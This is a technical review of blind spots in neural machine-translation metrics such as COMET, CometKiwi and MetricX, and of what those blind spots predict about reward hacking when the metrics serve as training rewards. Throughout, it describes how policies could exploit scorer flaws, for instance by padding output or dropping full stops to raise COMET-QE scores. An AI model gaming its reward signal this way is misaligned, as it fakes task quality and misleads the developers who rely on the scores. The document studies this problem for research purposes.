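# What the Known Blind Spots of Neural Translation Metrics Predict About Reward Model Exploitation

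## How translation metrics work and how they become rewards

A machine translation metric is a program that scores translations. Developers use metrics to compare systems and decide which version to keep, because human raters are slow and expensive. Many current metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. These neural metrics have blind spots, which are types of error that they penalize less than human judges do, or even reward. Wrong numbers are a well-known example.

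Developers now also use these metrics to train translation systems to produce output that scores highly. The metric then serves as a reward model, which is a model that learns from human judgements and gives a score that another model, the policy, learns to raise. Chat assistants are trained in a similar way, and a long-standing worry there is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the scorer's flaws instead of doing the task better. Researchers often discover those flaws only after a policy has exploited them. In translation, they had documented many of the flaws beforehand, so it is possible to check whether known flaws predict what a policy will exploit.

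### Word overlap and human ratings

The older metrics measure overlap with a reference, a human translation of the same source text. BLEU computes the share of word sequences in the system's output, usually one to four words long, that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the output is too short. chrF makes a similar comparison with sequences of characters, so a wrong word ending lowers the score less than a wrong word does. Neither metric measures meaning. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) points out that replacing a word with its antonym lowers BLEU exactly as much as replacing it with a synonym.

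Neural metrics replace this counting with predicted human ratings. Most of the public ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds. In direct assessment (DA), mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and its severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major one 5, so a translation with two major errors and one minor error scores 11, and a perfect one scores 0. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), expert raters mark the errors but also choose an overall score from 0 to 100. DA ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs and MQM ratings only seven, so a metric learns how heavily to penalize a serious error mostly from a few language pairs.

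### Inside a neural metric

COMET is the metric that recurs most often in this literature. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built it in four steps:

1. A pretrained multilingual encoder (XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words in many languages) turns each word piece of the source, the translation and the reference into a vector. It processes the three texts separately.
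2. A learned weighting combines the encoder's layers, and an average over the word pieces then gives one vector per text: $s$ for the source, $h$ for the translation, $r$ for the reference.
3. The metric joins products and differences of these vectors into one long vector, $x = [h;\, r;\, h \odot s;\, h \odot r;\, |h-s|;\, |h-r|]$, where $\odot$ multiplies element by element.
4. A small regression network maps $x$ to a score. Training minimizes the squared difference between that score and the human rating.

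The averaging in step 2 happens before the texts are compared. In a long sentence, one wrong digit may shift the average only slightly, and the regression network has to learn from the ratings that this particular small shift matters. This could explain some blind spots, though the architecture alone does not prove it.

COMET is a reference-based metric, while quality estimation (QE) scores a translation from the source text alone. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the source and translation into a single input, so the encoder relates the words of one directly to the words of the other. A two-layer network then computes the score from the vector of the first token, a marker that represents the whole input. With QE, a developer can train on a million new sentences without human translations of them.

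BLEURT, another metric, encodes the translation together with the reference. xCOMET gives a score and also marks the spans that contain errors. MetricX, from Google, predicts an MQM score, so lower is better. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained a single 13-billion-parameter model to work with or without a reference, first on DA ratings and then on a mixture of MQM and DA ratings. For MetricX-25, the team converted a general language model, Gemma 3, into an encoder and put a regression layer on top.

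| Family | Texts the metric takes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | source, translation, reference | one score, higher is better |
| COMET-QE, CometKiwi | source, translation | one score, higher is better |
| BLEURT | translation, reference | one score, higher is better |
| xCOMET | translation with source, reference or both | a score and error spans |
| MetricX-24, MetricX-25 | source, translation, optionally a reference | predicted MQM score, lower is better |

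### What a good correlation can hide

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with fresh human ratings, an exercise they call meta-evaluation. At the system level they ask whether the metric ranks whole translation systems as the raters do. At the segment level they ask the same about single sentences or paragraphs. One simple statistic, which Rei and colleagues used for COMET, is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

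where $C$ counts the pairs of translations that the metric puts in the same order as the raters and $D$ counts the rest. For English to German, BLEU reached 0.248 and the version of COMET trained on MQM ratings reached 0.398.

At the system level, WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which gives a metric credit for reaching the same statistical conclusion as the raters about which of two systems is better. The 2025 segment-level measure compared only translations of the same source and accounted for ties. *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes the 2026 round, which kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems but used a correlation of pairwise score differences for segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 version of COMET scored 0.709 at the system level and 0.539 at the segment level. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose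 model prompted to act as a judge, scored 0.849 and 0.489. Plain chrF scored 0.789 and 0.554, ahead of COMET on both, which surprised the organizers. They had chosen difficult source texts with long paragraphs, so the result may not carry over to easier material.

One baseline from that round scores the translation without access to the source or the reference, so it cannot detect a fluent sentence about the wrong subject. It still reached 0.494 at the segment level, compared with 0.484 for CometKiwi, which does take the source. On this test set, at least, a QE metric's agreement with human raters was therefore weak evidence that it had compared meanings.

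Averages also hide rare errors. Suppose one translation in two hundred contains a serious flaw. About one in a hundred randomly drawn pairs of translations would then include a flawed one. A metric that ranked every such pair wrongly would lose about one percentage point of accuracy, which is less than the gap between two successive versions of MetricX on English to German.

Juraska and colleagues found flaws of this kind in MetricX-23. They damaged existing translations in set ways and checked how often the metric ranked the original above the damaged copy. It did so for 57.75% of translations with missing text and 38.14% of those with duplicated text, so it usually failed to score duplicated translations lower than the originals. Researchers had to look for these failures specifically, but could then repair them. Extra training on a small number of artificial examples, along with more DA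 ratings, raised the figures to 96% and 99% in the main MetricX-24 model.

Metrics also miss failures that occur naturally. In the 2025 round, some systems translated English into Serbian in Latin script instead of the required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues counted any translation with a human score below 10 out of 100 as catastrophic and measured how well each metric detected these translations using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, MetricX-25 49%, COMET 42% and chrF 17%. For Russian, the second human reached only 13%, about the same as the metrics, so the human advantage depends on the kind of failure.

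Some of the systems at WMT had used metrics in their own training, a further weakness of meta-evaluation that bears directly on rewards. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems most likely to have done so, COMET's system-level score for agreement with humans rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely moved (0.789 to 0.786). So COMET agreed less with humans when the comparison included systems that developers may have tuned to score well on it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) similarly warns that an automatic ranking may favor systems that select their outputs with a metric. Careful studies therefore use human raters or a held-out metric, one that played no part in the optimization.

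### How a metric differs from a chat reward model

A neural metric and a chat assistant's reward model are close relatives. Both usually start from a pretrained language model, and both learn a single number from human judgements. The usual difference lies in the judgements. Metrics mostly learn from absolute ratings, whereas people who train chat reward models typically show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A common training loss for the chat case is

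$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^+) - R(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns the difference in reward into a probability. Only the difference counts. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so such a model has no fixed zero. A metric trained on MQM does, since 0 means a translation without errors.

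Whether a metric is trained on ratings or on comparisons matters less than it seems. Rei and colleagues also trained a version of COMET on pairs of better and worse translations, and it beat both of their rating-based versions on seven of the eight language pairs with English as the source. More importantly, the optimization methods described below mostly compare translations of the same source, so any advantage of an absolute scale largely cancels out. For a metric used as a reward, segment-level figures are therefore more informative than system-level figures, which can be higher for several metrics. The tasks themselves differ more, because a translator can check a translation against its source, whereas raters of a chat response may reasonably disagree about what a good answer would be.

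### Five ways to turn a metric into a target

The mildest methods leave the policy unchanged and only choose among its samples. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the translation that a metric finds most similar, on average, to the others:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i \in C} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y_j \in S} u(x, y_i, y_j).$$

Here $x$ is the source, $C$ is the set of candidates, $S$ is a set of samples that stand in for the missing reference, and $u$ is the metric. Amrhein and Sennrich drew 100 samples and used them as both $C$ and $S$. Averaging over $S$ favors candidates that resemble most of what the policy produces, so an outlier is chosen only if the metric wrongly scores it as similar to typical samples.

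QE reranking has no such pull. It samples $k$ translations and keeps the one with the highest QE score $q$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_k\}} q(x, y).$$

The metric only has to overrate one unusual output for that output to be selected. But with both methods, an output that the policy produces with probability $p$ has at most a $kp$ chance of being selected from $k$ samples. With 128 samples, an output that the policy produces once in a million attempts can be selected at most about once in 7,800 times.

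Training removes that ceiling, because the policy itself changes and later samples come from the changed policy. From here the ordering is rougher, since the number of updates counts for as much as the formula. Minimum risk training, a 2016 method by Shen and colleagues that Amrhein and Sennrich name as one route by which developers could optimize towards blind spots, adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to lower the expected cost over a set of samples $S(x)$:

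$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_x \sum_{y \in S(x)} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S(x)} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}\, \Delta(y, y^*).$$

The cost $\Delta$ could be the negative of a metric's score, $y^*$ is the reference, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weights favor the most likely samples. In this form, every training sentence comes with a human reference that the metric can compare with the output.

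Reward ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) can drop the reference. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, combined it with QE metrics and source text alone. Each round runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of source sentences (1,024 in their experiments).
2. Sample $k$ translations of each from the current policy (they used $k = 8$).
3. Keep the translation with the highest QE score.
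4. Fine-tune the policy on the kept translations, and start again with the new policy.

Each round consists of QE reranking followed by fine-tuning on the selected outputs. If fine-tuning reproduced those outputs exactly, a given output could become at most 8 times as likely per round, and at most $8^{10}$ (about a billion) times as likely over ten rounds. Real fine-tuning is inexact, so the increase can be smaller, or larger if the model generalizes from the selected outputs. This compounding still shows how an error too rare to notice at the start can come to dominate, and He and colleagues did see some training runs collapse.

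Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the method behind many recent translation models. It learns from every sample in the group, pushing the good ones up and the bad ones down. For each source the policy produces $G$ translations with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and each translation gets an advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_R$ their standard deviation. Training then maximizes the following objective, as given in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

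$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of the $t$-th token divided by the old one. Clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far in a single update, though small moves can add up over thousands of updates. The last term penalizes distance from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the developer sets its weight $\beta$ according to how much drift is acceptable.

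The advantage formula causes two problems when the metric is imperfect. Subtracting the mean discards information about absolute quality, so training still reinforces the least bad of eight poor translations. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If eight translations are equally good and their scores differ only by noise in the third decimal place, that noise becomes a full-strength training signal. *GRRM* (2026) reports that language models that judge translations one at a time are poor at distinguishing between members of a group, and proposes scoring the whole group jointly. This improves the comparisons but, as the paper acknowledges, does not restore the information about absolute quality.

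Developers now seldom rely on a single metric. *CAT-Translate* (2026) pairs MetricX-24 with BLEU, explicitly to offset the weaknesses of each, and *PEGRL* (2026) pairs CometKiwi with an overlap metric and penalizes overlong outputs. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) instead uses a language model that grades accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit. For TranslateGemma, the Google Translate Research Team (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026) used MetricX first to pick the best of 128 samples as training data and then as one of five rewards in reinforcement learning. Professional raters preferred the largest resulting model to its predecessor in most of the ten language pairs they checked. From Japanese to English, however, the MQM score worsened from 11.6 to 13.4. The team traced the loss to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. The team did not test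 the training stages separately, so the rewards may not have caused the loss, but Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) had already listed names among COMET's weak points.

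## Tests with planted errors: numbers, names, negation and omissions

Much of what researchers know about these blind spots comes from challenge sets. A challenge set consists of pairs of translations, one acceptable and one with an error that the designer added on purpose. Because the designer already knows which translation is better, nobody has to collect human ratings. A metric passes on a pair if it scores the better translation higher.

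*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 examples, many of them built automatically, in 146 language pairs. They cover 68 kinds of error, from a changed digit to a failure of common sense. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) is narrower but more controlled, with about 31,000 examples of 35 kinds of error. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues used Google Translate to translate sentences of 15 to 25 words from ten languages into English, corrected serious errors by hand, and then introduced exactly one error into each copy.

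### How a pair is built and scored

One ACES example starts from a Spanish sentence about the musicians who influenced an album. The metric receives a human reference and two candidates:

- Reference: "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album."
- Correct candidate: "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though."
- Flawed candidate: "Michael Jackson, Prince and Garza were, however, influences on the album."

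The flawed candidate is the reference with one name replaced, so it shares ten of its eleven words with the reference, while the correct candidate shares only six. A reference-based metric passes only if the wrong name lowers the score by more than the extra overlap raises it. Amrhein and colleagues also built easier versions of such pairs. In the easiest, the two candidates differ only in the name or number.

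The score for a whole set is again $\tau = (C - D)/(C + D)$, but $C$ now counts the pairs in which the correct candidate scores strictly higher, and $D$ counts all the others, including ties. A metric that gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right has $\tau = 0.4$. Guessing gives about 0, and a metric that never scores the correct candidate higher gets −1. Since every pair falls into $C$ or $D$, $\tau$ equals $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of pairs the metric gets right. DEMETR reports $a$ and also gives no credit for ties, so its results convert to the same scale.

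Counting ties as failures makes sense for a metric that will serve as a reward, because a policy won't learn to avoid an error that doesn't lower its reward.

### Results by type of error

The table gives $\tau$ for seven metrics. ACES groups errors in numbers and names with wrong dates, wrong units and invented words, and has no separate figure for negation. The negation row therefore shows DEMETR's average for ten kinds of critical error, including negation, wrong numbers and wrong names. DEMETR used 2021 versions of COMET and COMET-QE and did not test MetricX or CometKiwi. The two MetricX columns show 2022 models of the same size, one trained only on DA ratings and the other on both DA and MQM ratings.

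| Planted error | chrF | BLEURT-20 | COMET | MetricX (DA) | MetricX (DA and MQM) | COMET-QE | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and names (wider group) | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Negation (with other critical errors) | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.69 | – |
| Omission | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Addition | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.54 | 0.36 |
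| Source text left untranslated | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Wrong language | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.25 | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.36 |

The top two rows both include wrong numbers and names, but BLEURT-20 was almost perfect on DEMETR's critical errors and barely better than chance on the ACES group. Much of the difference probably comes from how the designers built the pairs. In DEMETR the two candidates are identical except for the error, while in many ACES pairs the flawed candidate is closer to the reference than the correct one, as in the Madonna example.

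Other results in ACES support this explanation. As the flawed candidate's wording moved closer to the reference and the correct candidate's moved away, the average $\tau$ of reference-based metrics fell much more steeply than that of QE metrics. One group of pairs used sentences that reuse nearly all of the reference's words in a different order, for example by swapping Oslo and Zurich in a list of conference sites and dates. On these pairs, reference-based metrics averaged 0.05 and QE metrics 0.23. In another comparison, the correct candidate used either the reference's own word or a synonym. The synonym lowered the average $\tau$ of reference-based metrics by 0.22 when the error was a real hallucinated word and by 0.44 when it was an untranslated word, but made almost no difference to QE metrics. A reference therefore helps a metric recognize good wording, but it also raises the score of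 a near copy with a false detail. The same could happen in MBR decoding, where other samples take the place of the reference.

The omission and addition rows are best read together because Amrhein and colleagues built both tests from the same kind of translation pair. They translated a source sentence twice, once whole and once with a phrase removed. To test omission, they paired the two translations with the whole source, so the shorter translation was wrong. To test addition, they paired them with the shortened source and a matching reference, so the longer one was wrong. A metric that always scores the longer text higher would get +1 on omission and −1 on addition without comparing either translation with the source.

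One entrant, HWTSC-TLM, is a language model that takes only the translation as input. It got 0.35 on omission and −0.36 on addition, while COMET-QE got 0.40 and −0.54. COMET-QE therefore did no better on these pairs than a model with no access to the source, and it may seem to catch omissions mostly because it tends to score longer text higher. CometKiwi got 0.83 and 0.36, so it clearly did compare the translation's content with the source. These results predict that a policy trained against COMET-QE could raise its reward by adding plausible phrases that are not in the source.

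The table's row for copied source text averages results for single untranslated words and whole sentences copied from the source. Most reference-based metrics had little trouble with whole-sentence copies, because a copy in the wrong language looks unlike the reference. Some QE metrics almost always scored the copy above the real translation. Amrhein and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which represents the source and its copy identically, so the two appear to match perfectly. CometKiwi, also a QE metric, recognized most whole-sentence copies, so its low average comes from single untranslated words.

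The wrong-language row probably exaggerates the weakness. The flawed candidate is a human translation into a similar language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, while the correct one is machine output that may contain errors. A QE metric that receives no target-language label has no information about which language the user requested, and Amrhein and colleagues expected QE metrics to fail. But a reference in the right language did not always help, since COMET-22 had one and still scored −0.32. Whatever the cause, if a fluent Catalan sentence scores as high as the requested Spanish one, a policy can drift into the wrong language without losing reward.

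The two MetricX columns suggest that training data shape these weaknesses as much as architecture does. Adding MQM ratings raised the result for numbers and names from 0.54 to 0.71, but lowered it for omissions, additions, untranslated text and wrong languages. Results for a pair of smaller MetricX models changed in the same directions. The results may have fallen because the systems that professionals rated seldom added whole phrases or switched language, which left few examples of such failures in the ratings. That would fit with the later repair of MetricX, in which a small number of artificial examples fixed most failures on duplicated and missing text.

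Amrhein and colleagues also combine their categories into a single ACES-Score, which runs from −29.1 to 29.1. They give a weight of 5 to the most serious categories, including addition and omission, and a weight of 1 to untranslated text and wrong languages, which other software can easily detect. KG-BERTScore, a QE metric that compares word vectors and also matches named entities, won in 2022 with a score of 17.28. Yet its $\tau$ on untranslated text was −0.46, so on average it failed on about 73% of those pairs. Such an average can help a developer choose a metric for evaluation, but it is a poor guide for choosing a reward, because an optimizer can concentrate on the one category where the metric fails.

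### How small a penalty can be

Passing on a pair requires only that the flawed candidate score lower, by any margin at all. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also measured how far the score falls. They divided the drop caused by each error by the drop caused by an almost empty translation (a single full stop, since most metrics reject empty text):

$$z = \frac{M(t) - M(t')}{M(t) - M(\text{empty})}.$$

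Here $M$ is the metric, $t$ is the original translation and $t'$ is the damaged one. The ratio lets us compare metrics with different scales, but only roughly, because it depends on how each metric scores the empty translation.

For a wrong number, the average $z$ ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07 across metrics, so even the most sensitive metric deducted only about a fourteenth of what it deducted for translating nothing. For a plausible added word that changed the meaning, the average was between 0.032 and 0.12. Repeating the last word of the sentence four times hardly misleads anyone, but the average for that error was between 0.086 and 0.72.

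BERTScore, which compares the word vectors of translation and reference without training on human ratings, deducted 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case. COMET-QE deducted 0.41 for swapping two neighboring words but only 0.16 for replacing a name and 0.16 for reversing a statement with "not". The wrong number, replaced name and reversed statement are under-penalized errors, meaning that the score falls, but by much less than the harm to the meaning warrants.

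A metric can therefore rank translations accurately while deducting very little for an error. BLEURT-20 ranked 98.8% of the pairs with critical errors correctly. That average covers ten error types of roughly equal size, so the metric must have ranked at least about 88% of the pairs correctly for every type, even if all its mistakes fell on one. It almost certainly detects most wrong numbers and negations when nothing else differs. For a reward, the size of the deduction matters more, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure it.

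COMET-QE had more basic problems. It correctly ranked 89.9% of pairs with minor errors but only 84.5% of those with critical ones. When Karpinska and colleagues replaced the translation with an unrelated sentence, COMET-QE scored the real translation higher only about half the time. It also scored a translation without its final full stop above the complete one in 88% of cases. A missing full stop matters little to a reader, but this result supports an unusually clear prediction that a policy trained on COMET-QE could gain reward by leaving out full stops.

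The lack of a reference does not explain these failures. PRISM-QE also works without a reference, and it ranked 97.6% of all DEMETR pairs correctly, compared with 85.2% for COMET-QE. PRISM-QE scores a translation with a neural translation model instead of a model trained on ratings.

### Which weaknesses persist

A year later Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), in *ACES*, ran their examples through the metrics submitted to WMT 2023. Again no metric led in every category, and the hardest categories, including addition and wrong language, were much the same. Reference-based metrics still relied too much on wording shared with the reference and too little on the source. Among metrics that teams had entered in both years, some new versions were worse overall, and even those that improved overall got worse in some categories. A developer who replaces an old reward with a newer version of the same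 metric therefore cannot assume that it still catches every error the old one caught.

Lavie and colleagues conclude from the 2025 challenge sets that automatic evaluation still has major weaknesses. Metrics can give high scores to fluent text that is unrelated to the source. COMET-QE's trouble with unrelated sentences in DEMETR was an early case of this. Metrics also show systematic gender bias, behave erratically on very poor or unusual output, and agree poorly with human raters for low-resource languages.

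ACES had already measured gender bias in 2022. In one example, a manager fires a baker, and the German source uses the feminine form of "baker". The English reference has only "baker", and the metric is used to score translations with "female baker" and "male baker". Whatever the gender in the source, COMET-20, the 2020 version of COMET, mostly scored the male translation higher, while COMET-QE mostly scored the female one higher. CometKiwi usually scored the correct translation higher for both genders. As reward models, COMET-20 and COMET-QE would thus push a policy in opposite directions, even though they belong to the same family.

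There is less evidence on language models used as judges. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, was entered in 2023, but Amrhein and colleagues report that CometKiwi and KG-BERTScore had the two best ACES-Scores that year. In the 2025 round, Lavie and colleagues prompted twelve language models to grade ordinary translations. GPT-4.1 did best at the segment level, with 0.489, and Claude 4 reached 0.352. Llama 4 Maverick reached 0.176, below the 0.193 of a baseline that takes only the source as input and so gives every translation of a sentence the same score.

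More elaborate judges did better. TASER, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, reached 0.549 when it had a reference, close to the best traditional metrics. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The figures also come from natural translations, so they do not show which planted errors a judge would miss. They do suggest that a judge that grades in round numbers may give the same score to a correct translation and one with a wrong date, in which case a policy gets no reward for fixing the date.

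Another task in the same round asked systems to mark where the errors were. The best entry, GemSpanEval, reached an average F1 of 13.5% for overlap with the human markings, and one that prompted OpenAI's reasoning models reached 11.6%. A second human rater reached 47.5% on the 14 language pairs that had two ratings, but only about 12% for English to Japanese and English to Chinese. Low overlap therefore partly reflects disagreement among people about where an error begins and ends. Even so, developers cannot yet count on these systems to find the words that a reward should penalize.

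Challenge set designers have also begun to test more unusual outputs. WMT's 2026 call for challenge sets lists a 2025 set of low-quality translations, empty strings and language variants, and another for African languages. A competent translation system seldom returns an empty string, but a policy might during a failing training run, so such tests are more informative about rewards than their relevance to everyday translation would suggest.

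### Attacks that lower the score

Challenge sets contain errors that someone thought of. An adversarial attack instead lets a program search for small edits that change a metric's score. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, attacked BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET in this way. The experiment ran as follows:

1. They took 19,000 German-to-English translations from the 2012, 2017 and 2022 rounds of WMT and rescaled each metric to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
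2. Four search programs edited the translations. One filled in masked words, one substituted words, one deleted words and one changed characters.
3. They kept an edit if it lowered the metric by more than one standard deviation while the text stayed reasonably fluent according to GPT-2, a small language model.
4. People rated how well a sample of the originals and the edited versions preserved the meaning of the reference.

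The search produced 102,176 successful edits. The mask-filling program succeeded on at least 98% of translations against BERTScore and BLEURT, but on only about 20% against COMET. Deleting words worked better than mask-filling against COMET, with a success rate of 50 to 53%. Changing single characters seldom worked against any of the three metrics.

In one case the program changed "a large pot" to "a large casserole". COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations, while the human rating fell by 0.95. Huang and Baldwin compared the two drops for all 36 combinations of metric, year and attack, and in 25 the metric's score fell significantly more than the human rating. They conclude that metrics tend to over-penalize degraded translations.

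This conclusion is only partly justified, because the search kept only edits that had lowered the metric's score by more than one standard deviation. When cases are selected for one judge's large deductions, a second judge will usually look more lenient on them. The experiment shows that over-penalized edits exist and are easy to find, but not that metrics are too harsh on errors in general. It is also compatible with the tiny penalties in DEMETR, because a metric can penalize "casserole" too heavily and a wrong year too lightly.

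The results for recent translations may matter more for optimization, because as a policy improves, its reward must reflect small differences between good translations. On the 2022 data, where the original translations were better, the two word-replacing attacks reduced BLEURT's correlation with human ratings by more than 0.2 and COMET's by more than 0.4. Huang and Baldwin suggest that the two metrics were trained on older, weaker translations and could not assess small changes to good ones.

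### Which attack results an optimizer can use

An edit that damages a translation can affect its score in three ways that matter here:

- The score falls too far, as with COMET and the casserole.
- The score stays put, or nearly so, although the meaning breaks. Wrong numbers come close to this on several metrics.
- The score rises, as it often did when COMET-QE scored a translation with an added phrase or without its full stop.

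Huang and Baldwin searched only for falling scores, so their experiment could not have found the other two results. An optimizer searches for higher scores. In QE reranking, an edit that lowers the score makes a sample less likely to be selected, and reinforcement learning makes low-scoring outputs rarer. A policy therefore cannot gain reward by producing over-penalized translations, even though over-penalization is a flaw in the metric.

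A metric that penalizes a good but unusual word can still do some damage, because the policy will learn to avoid that word and its translations may become more uniform. In GRPO, one severely penalized sample also lowers the group's average, so mediocre samples in the same group can get more credit than they should. The policy loses some good options, but the penalty gives it no incentive to mistranslate.

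If an error doesn't change the score, optimization neither encourages nor discourages it directly. Other errors become rarer because they lower the reward, so this one makes up a growing share of those that remain. It can even become more common in absolute terms if it tends to occur with something the metric rewards, such as smoother phrasing. An error that raises the score is the most dangerous, because every round of selection or training favors it. COMET-QE's result for added phrases is therefore more worrying than its small deduction for a wrong name, even though a wrong name may do a reader more harm.

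### What planted errors cannot show

DEMETR compares each damaged translation with an otherwise identical undamaged copy. A policy's own samples rarely form such pairs. A sample with the right number may be worded more awkwardly than one with the wrong number, so their ranking depends on how much the number affects the metric's score relative to all the other differences.

Suppose two samples are equally good except that one contains a wrong number, which lowers its score by $d$. Suppose their scores also differ for unrelated reasons by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The sample with the wrong number then scores higher with probability $\Phi(-d/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a minimal pair, $s$ is zero, so the metric prefers the correct sample however small $d$ is. If $s$ is ten times as large as $d$, the sample with the wrong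 number scores higher 46% of the time. A metric could therefore get a perfect score on a challenge set and still do little to keep wrong numbers out of a policy's output.

The tests can also make a metric look worse than it would be in practice. The flawed candidate in the Madonna example is the reference with one name changed, but a real system that gets a name wrong will seldom match the reference in every other word. Some of the correct candidates in ACES contain errors of their own, which makes those pairs more realistic, but the designer still ensures that one candidate is clearly better. If all of a policy's samples are flawed, the metric has to rank them by how serious their flaws are, and a test set of correct and incorrect candidates provides little evidence of how well it can do that.

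The results also depend on which errors the designers chose. Karpinska and colleagues kept their replacements plausible, for instance by using only numbers from 1 to 12 for months. Amrhein and colleagues started from a standard list of accuracy errors and extended it. Both approaches are sensible for testing a metric on the mistakes that translation systems usually make, but an optimizer isn't limited to those mistakes and may find text that no designer would have thought to include. Even within one category, the form of the error matters. DEMETR tests untranslated words by leaving a foreign word intact in an English sentence, and COMET-QE caught 98.3% of these errors. ACES took its untranslated words from real machine output, where some were half adapted to the target language, and CometKiwi, a newer QE metric, did poorly on them.

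Automated attacks could widen the search if researchers reversed the attacks' usual goal and looked for edits that damage the meaning without lowering the score. Someone would still have to confirm that the meaning had changed, since the metric under attack cannot be used to check this. Even then, the search would not show how often a policy produces such text. A severe blind spot for copied source text has no effect on reranking if none of the samples contains any, while a slightly too small penalty for wrong numbers can matter a great deal if the policy often gets numbers wrong.

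## Hallucinated and degenerate outputs: what metrics flag in real translations

Hallucination, translated content with no basis in the source, is the most studied failure that translation systems produce naturally, outside constructed tests. It is rare between major languages. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, cite a count of five hallucinations in more than 100,000 translations by Microsoft's commercial system, though for some language pairs with less training data the rate is well above 10%. To study such a rare failure, researchers have to search a very large number of translations and have professionals label the suspicious ones.

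### Four grades of hallucination

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, distinguished the first three grades below in German-to-English output. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, added the fourth after studying translations by large language models at the company Language Weaver.

- Fully detached text has nothing to do with the source. A German sentence invited guests to move into their rooms and open the windows, and the system returned "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
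- Strongly detached text keeps a fragment of the source. A complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in Stockholm.
- Repetitive text, which the literature calls oscillatory, repeats words or phrases. One example is "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."
- A fluent addition is a word or short phrase inserted into a mostly correct translation. An English source mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation named the country as North Korea.

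### Detached and repetitive text

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins trained a translation model on two-thirds of a German-English corpus and used it to translate the rest, about 1.3 million sentences after cleaning. They selected up to 500 of the most suspicious translations according to each of ten detection methods, including COMET, COMET-QE and chrF. Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations. Even in this preselected pool, 60% were correct. Of the rest, 1,073 contained ordinary errors and 294 were hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 repetitive.

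Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested more detectors on the same pool, as the xCOMET team did later. The table combines their results. Each figure is an AUC, the probability (in percent) that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a worse score than a randomly chosen other translation, so guessing gives 50.

| Scorer | Information used | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Repetitive |
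|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | reference | 75.4 | 89.6 | – |
| BLEURT-20 | reference | 82.4 | 89.2 | 79.9 |
| COMET-22 | source, reference | 82.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | source, reference | 89.0 | 96.4 | 84.4 |
| COMET-QE | source | 70.2 | 66.1 | – |
| CometKiwi-XXL | source | 83.9 | 83.4 | 90.2 |
| xCOMET-XXL | source | 90.2 | 95.9 | 86.6 |
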